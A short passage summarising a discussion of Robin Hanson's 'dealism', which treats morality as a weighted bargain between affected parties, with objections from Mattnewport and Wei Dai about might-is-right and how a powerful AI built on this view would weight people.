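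Hanson called his view "dealism" and thought of morality as a deal between the parties it affects. This is another way to avoid the tie, because the parties needn't have equal weight. He said creatures get weight both for what they can offer and because others with something to offer care about them. He added that the best deals look much like maximising a weighted average of everyone's utilities.

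Mattnewport thought that such weights made the view closer to "might-is-right" than to utilitarianism. Wei Dai doubted that the best deals always maximise a weighted average. He also inferred that if Hanson programmed a powerful AI, other people's weights would depend on how much they had helped him build it, or how much the helpers cared about them. Someone born a century later could not have helped, so she would get weight only if the helpers cared about her, just as the people in the valley depend on the town's concern.
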